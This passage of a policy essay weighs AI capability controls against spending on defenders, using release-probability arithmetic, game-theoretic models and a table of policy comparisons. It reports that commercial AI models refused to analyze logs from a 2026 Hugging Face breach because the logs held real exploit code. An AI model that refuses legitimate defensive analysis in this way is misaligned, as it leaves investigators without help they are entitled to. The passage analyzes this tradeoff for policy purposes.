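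One public release removes the limit on N for everyone at once. The formula for the risk of catastrophe also gives the risk of a release, with publishers in place of attackers. If each of eight companies has an independent 30% chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If a government stops six of them from publishing, the chance is still 51%, so restraining three quarters of the companies cuts the risk by less than half. Once a model is published, the limit on N has only delayed its spread, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders did in the meantime.

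### When controls take tools from defenders

A control can keep a useful model from hospitals and software maintainers as well as from criminals. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A criminal organization may steal a model, distill one or buy access through a reseller, while a small hospital waits for authorized access. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction lengthens the time during which attackers have the capability and defenders don't.

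During its July 2026 breach, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models its staff tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead. The case shows that safeguards against helping attackers can also block someone who is investigating an attack. But those safeguards were on models already on sale, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of withholding a model altogether.

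Two models from July 2026 support giving defenders a head start. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch. If both get a better AI model at the same time, the attacker gains more, because the defender still has to wait for users. In the game, giving Mythos Preview to the defender 168 days early lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. It also gave the developer a better result than withholding the model from both sides.

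The 168-day figure is less precise than it looks. Landolt and colleagues took the models' skill levels from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and chose the cost of delay themselves. They also assumed that the attacker could not get a comparable model from anyone else during the head start.

Commey drops that last assumption and compares four policies: lasting restriction, a head start for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. With Commey's baseline numbers, the head start narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. But across 2,048 other combinations of numbers, immediate publication with safeguards wins most often.

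| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 44% |
| Head start for defenders, then publication | 31% |
| Lasting restriction | 18% |
| Publication with almost no safeguards | 7% |

These shares are not probabilities, since they depend on which numbers Commey considered plausible. Lasting restriction ranks first in 32% of cases with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones. The ranking depends heavily on the level of casual misuse, with lasting restriction first in 2.5% of cases when it is low and 38% when it is high. Casual attackers have few substitutes, so withholding a model delays them most. They might also leave a published model's safeguards in place, which a skilled attacker would remove.

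Pilz and colleagues add that defenders have the largest lead over individuals with little computing power and the smallest over well-funded states and companies. Withholding a model from everyone for longer may therefore do little against the strongest attackers, and it also keeps defenders from using the model.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

A government with another $10 million to spend needs to know whether putting it into control or defense would reduce harm more, given what it already spends on each.

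For recoverable attacks, expected harm is the number of actors multiplied by each one's chance of success and the damage per attack. A 10% cut in any of these reduces harm by 10%, so money should go wherever it produces the largest percentage cut. Suppose that spending a given sum on defense would lower attackers' success rate from 10% to 9%, reducing harm by 10%. If spending it on control would instead lower leakage from 20% to 15%, that would remove a quarter of the remaining attackers, and control would be the better choice. If it would lower leakage only from 90% to 85%, that would remove about 6% of them, and defense would be better. The same five-point cut reduces harm by a much larger percentage when leakage is already low.

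Defense may also deter attacks, a benefit this comparison leaves out. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) notes that criminals may not bother with a flaw if the defender is likely to find it first or to repair the damage soon after a break-in. Better testing and faster repair can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed.

The delay model lets us compare extra months of control with faster hardening. For an initial delay of six months, the table shows the effect of reducing T by a tenth and how much longer the control would have to last to have the same effect.

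| T | Further cut in harm if T falls by a tenth | Extra delay with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19% | 1.3 months |
| 2 years | 12% | 3.2 months |
| 10 years | 10% | 13 months |

If defenders are already fast, as large software companies are, a developer can match a 10% improvement in their speed by holding its model back for about six more weeks. For slow defenders, such as hospitals and water utilities, the developer would have to hold it back for more than another year, which is longer than most estimates of the entire lag between closed and open-weight models. Money for these slow defenders is therefore likely to do more good if it goes to their own staff and equipment, provided that it speeds them up.

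Delay and hardening also make each other more effective. For small changes, taking a month off T has the same effect as adding 1 + d/T months of delay. If T is two years, that is one month when there is no existing delay and two months when the delay is already two years. The number rises with delay because faster defenders accomplish more before the capability spreads.

The biosecurity forecasts also point to combining defenses with controls. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts expected measures such as mandatory DNA-order screening (a defense) and safeguards on AI models (a control) to bring the risk back close to its original level.

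Once a dangerous model's weights are public, more spending on control can't delay the spread of that capability, so the next dollar should go to defense. If only two or three companies have a capability, delaying its spread by another month may cost little more than a month of their sales, and control may be cheaper than defense until one of them publishes the weights.
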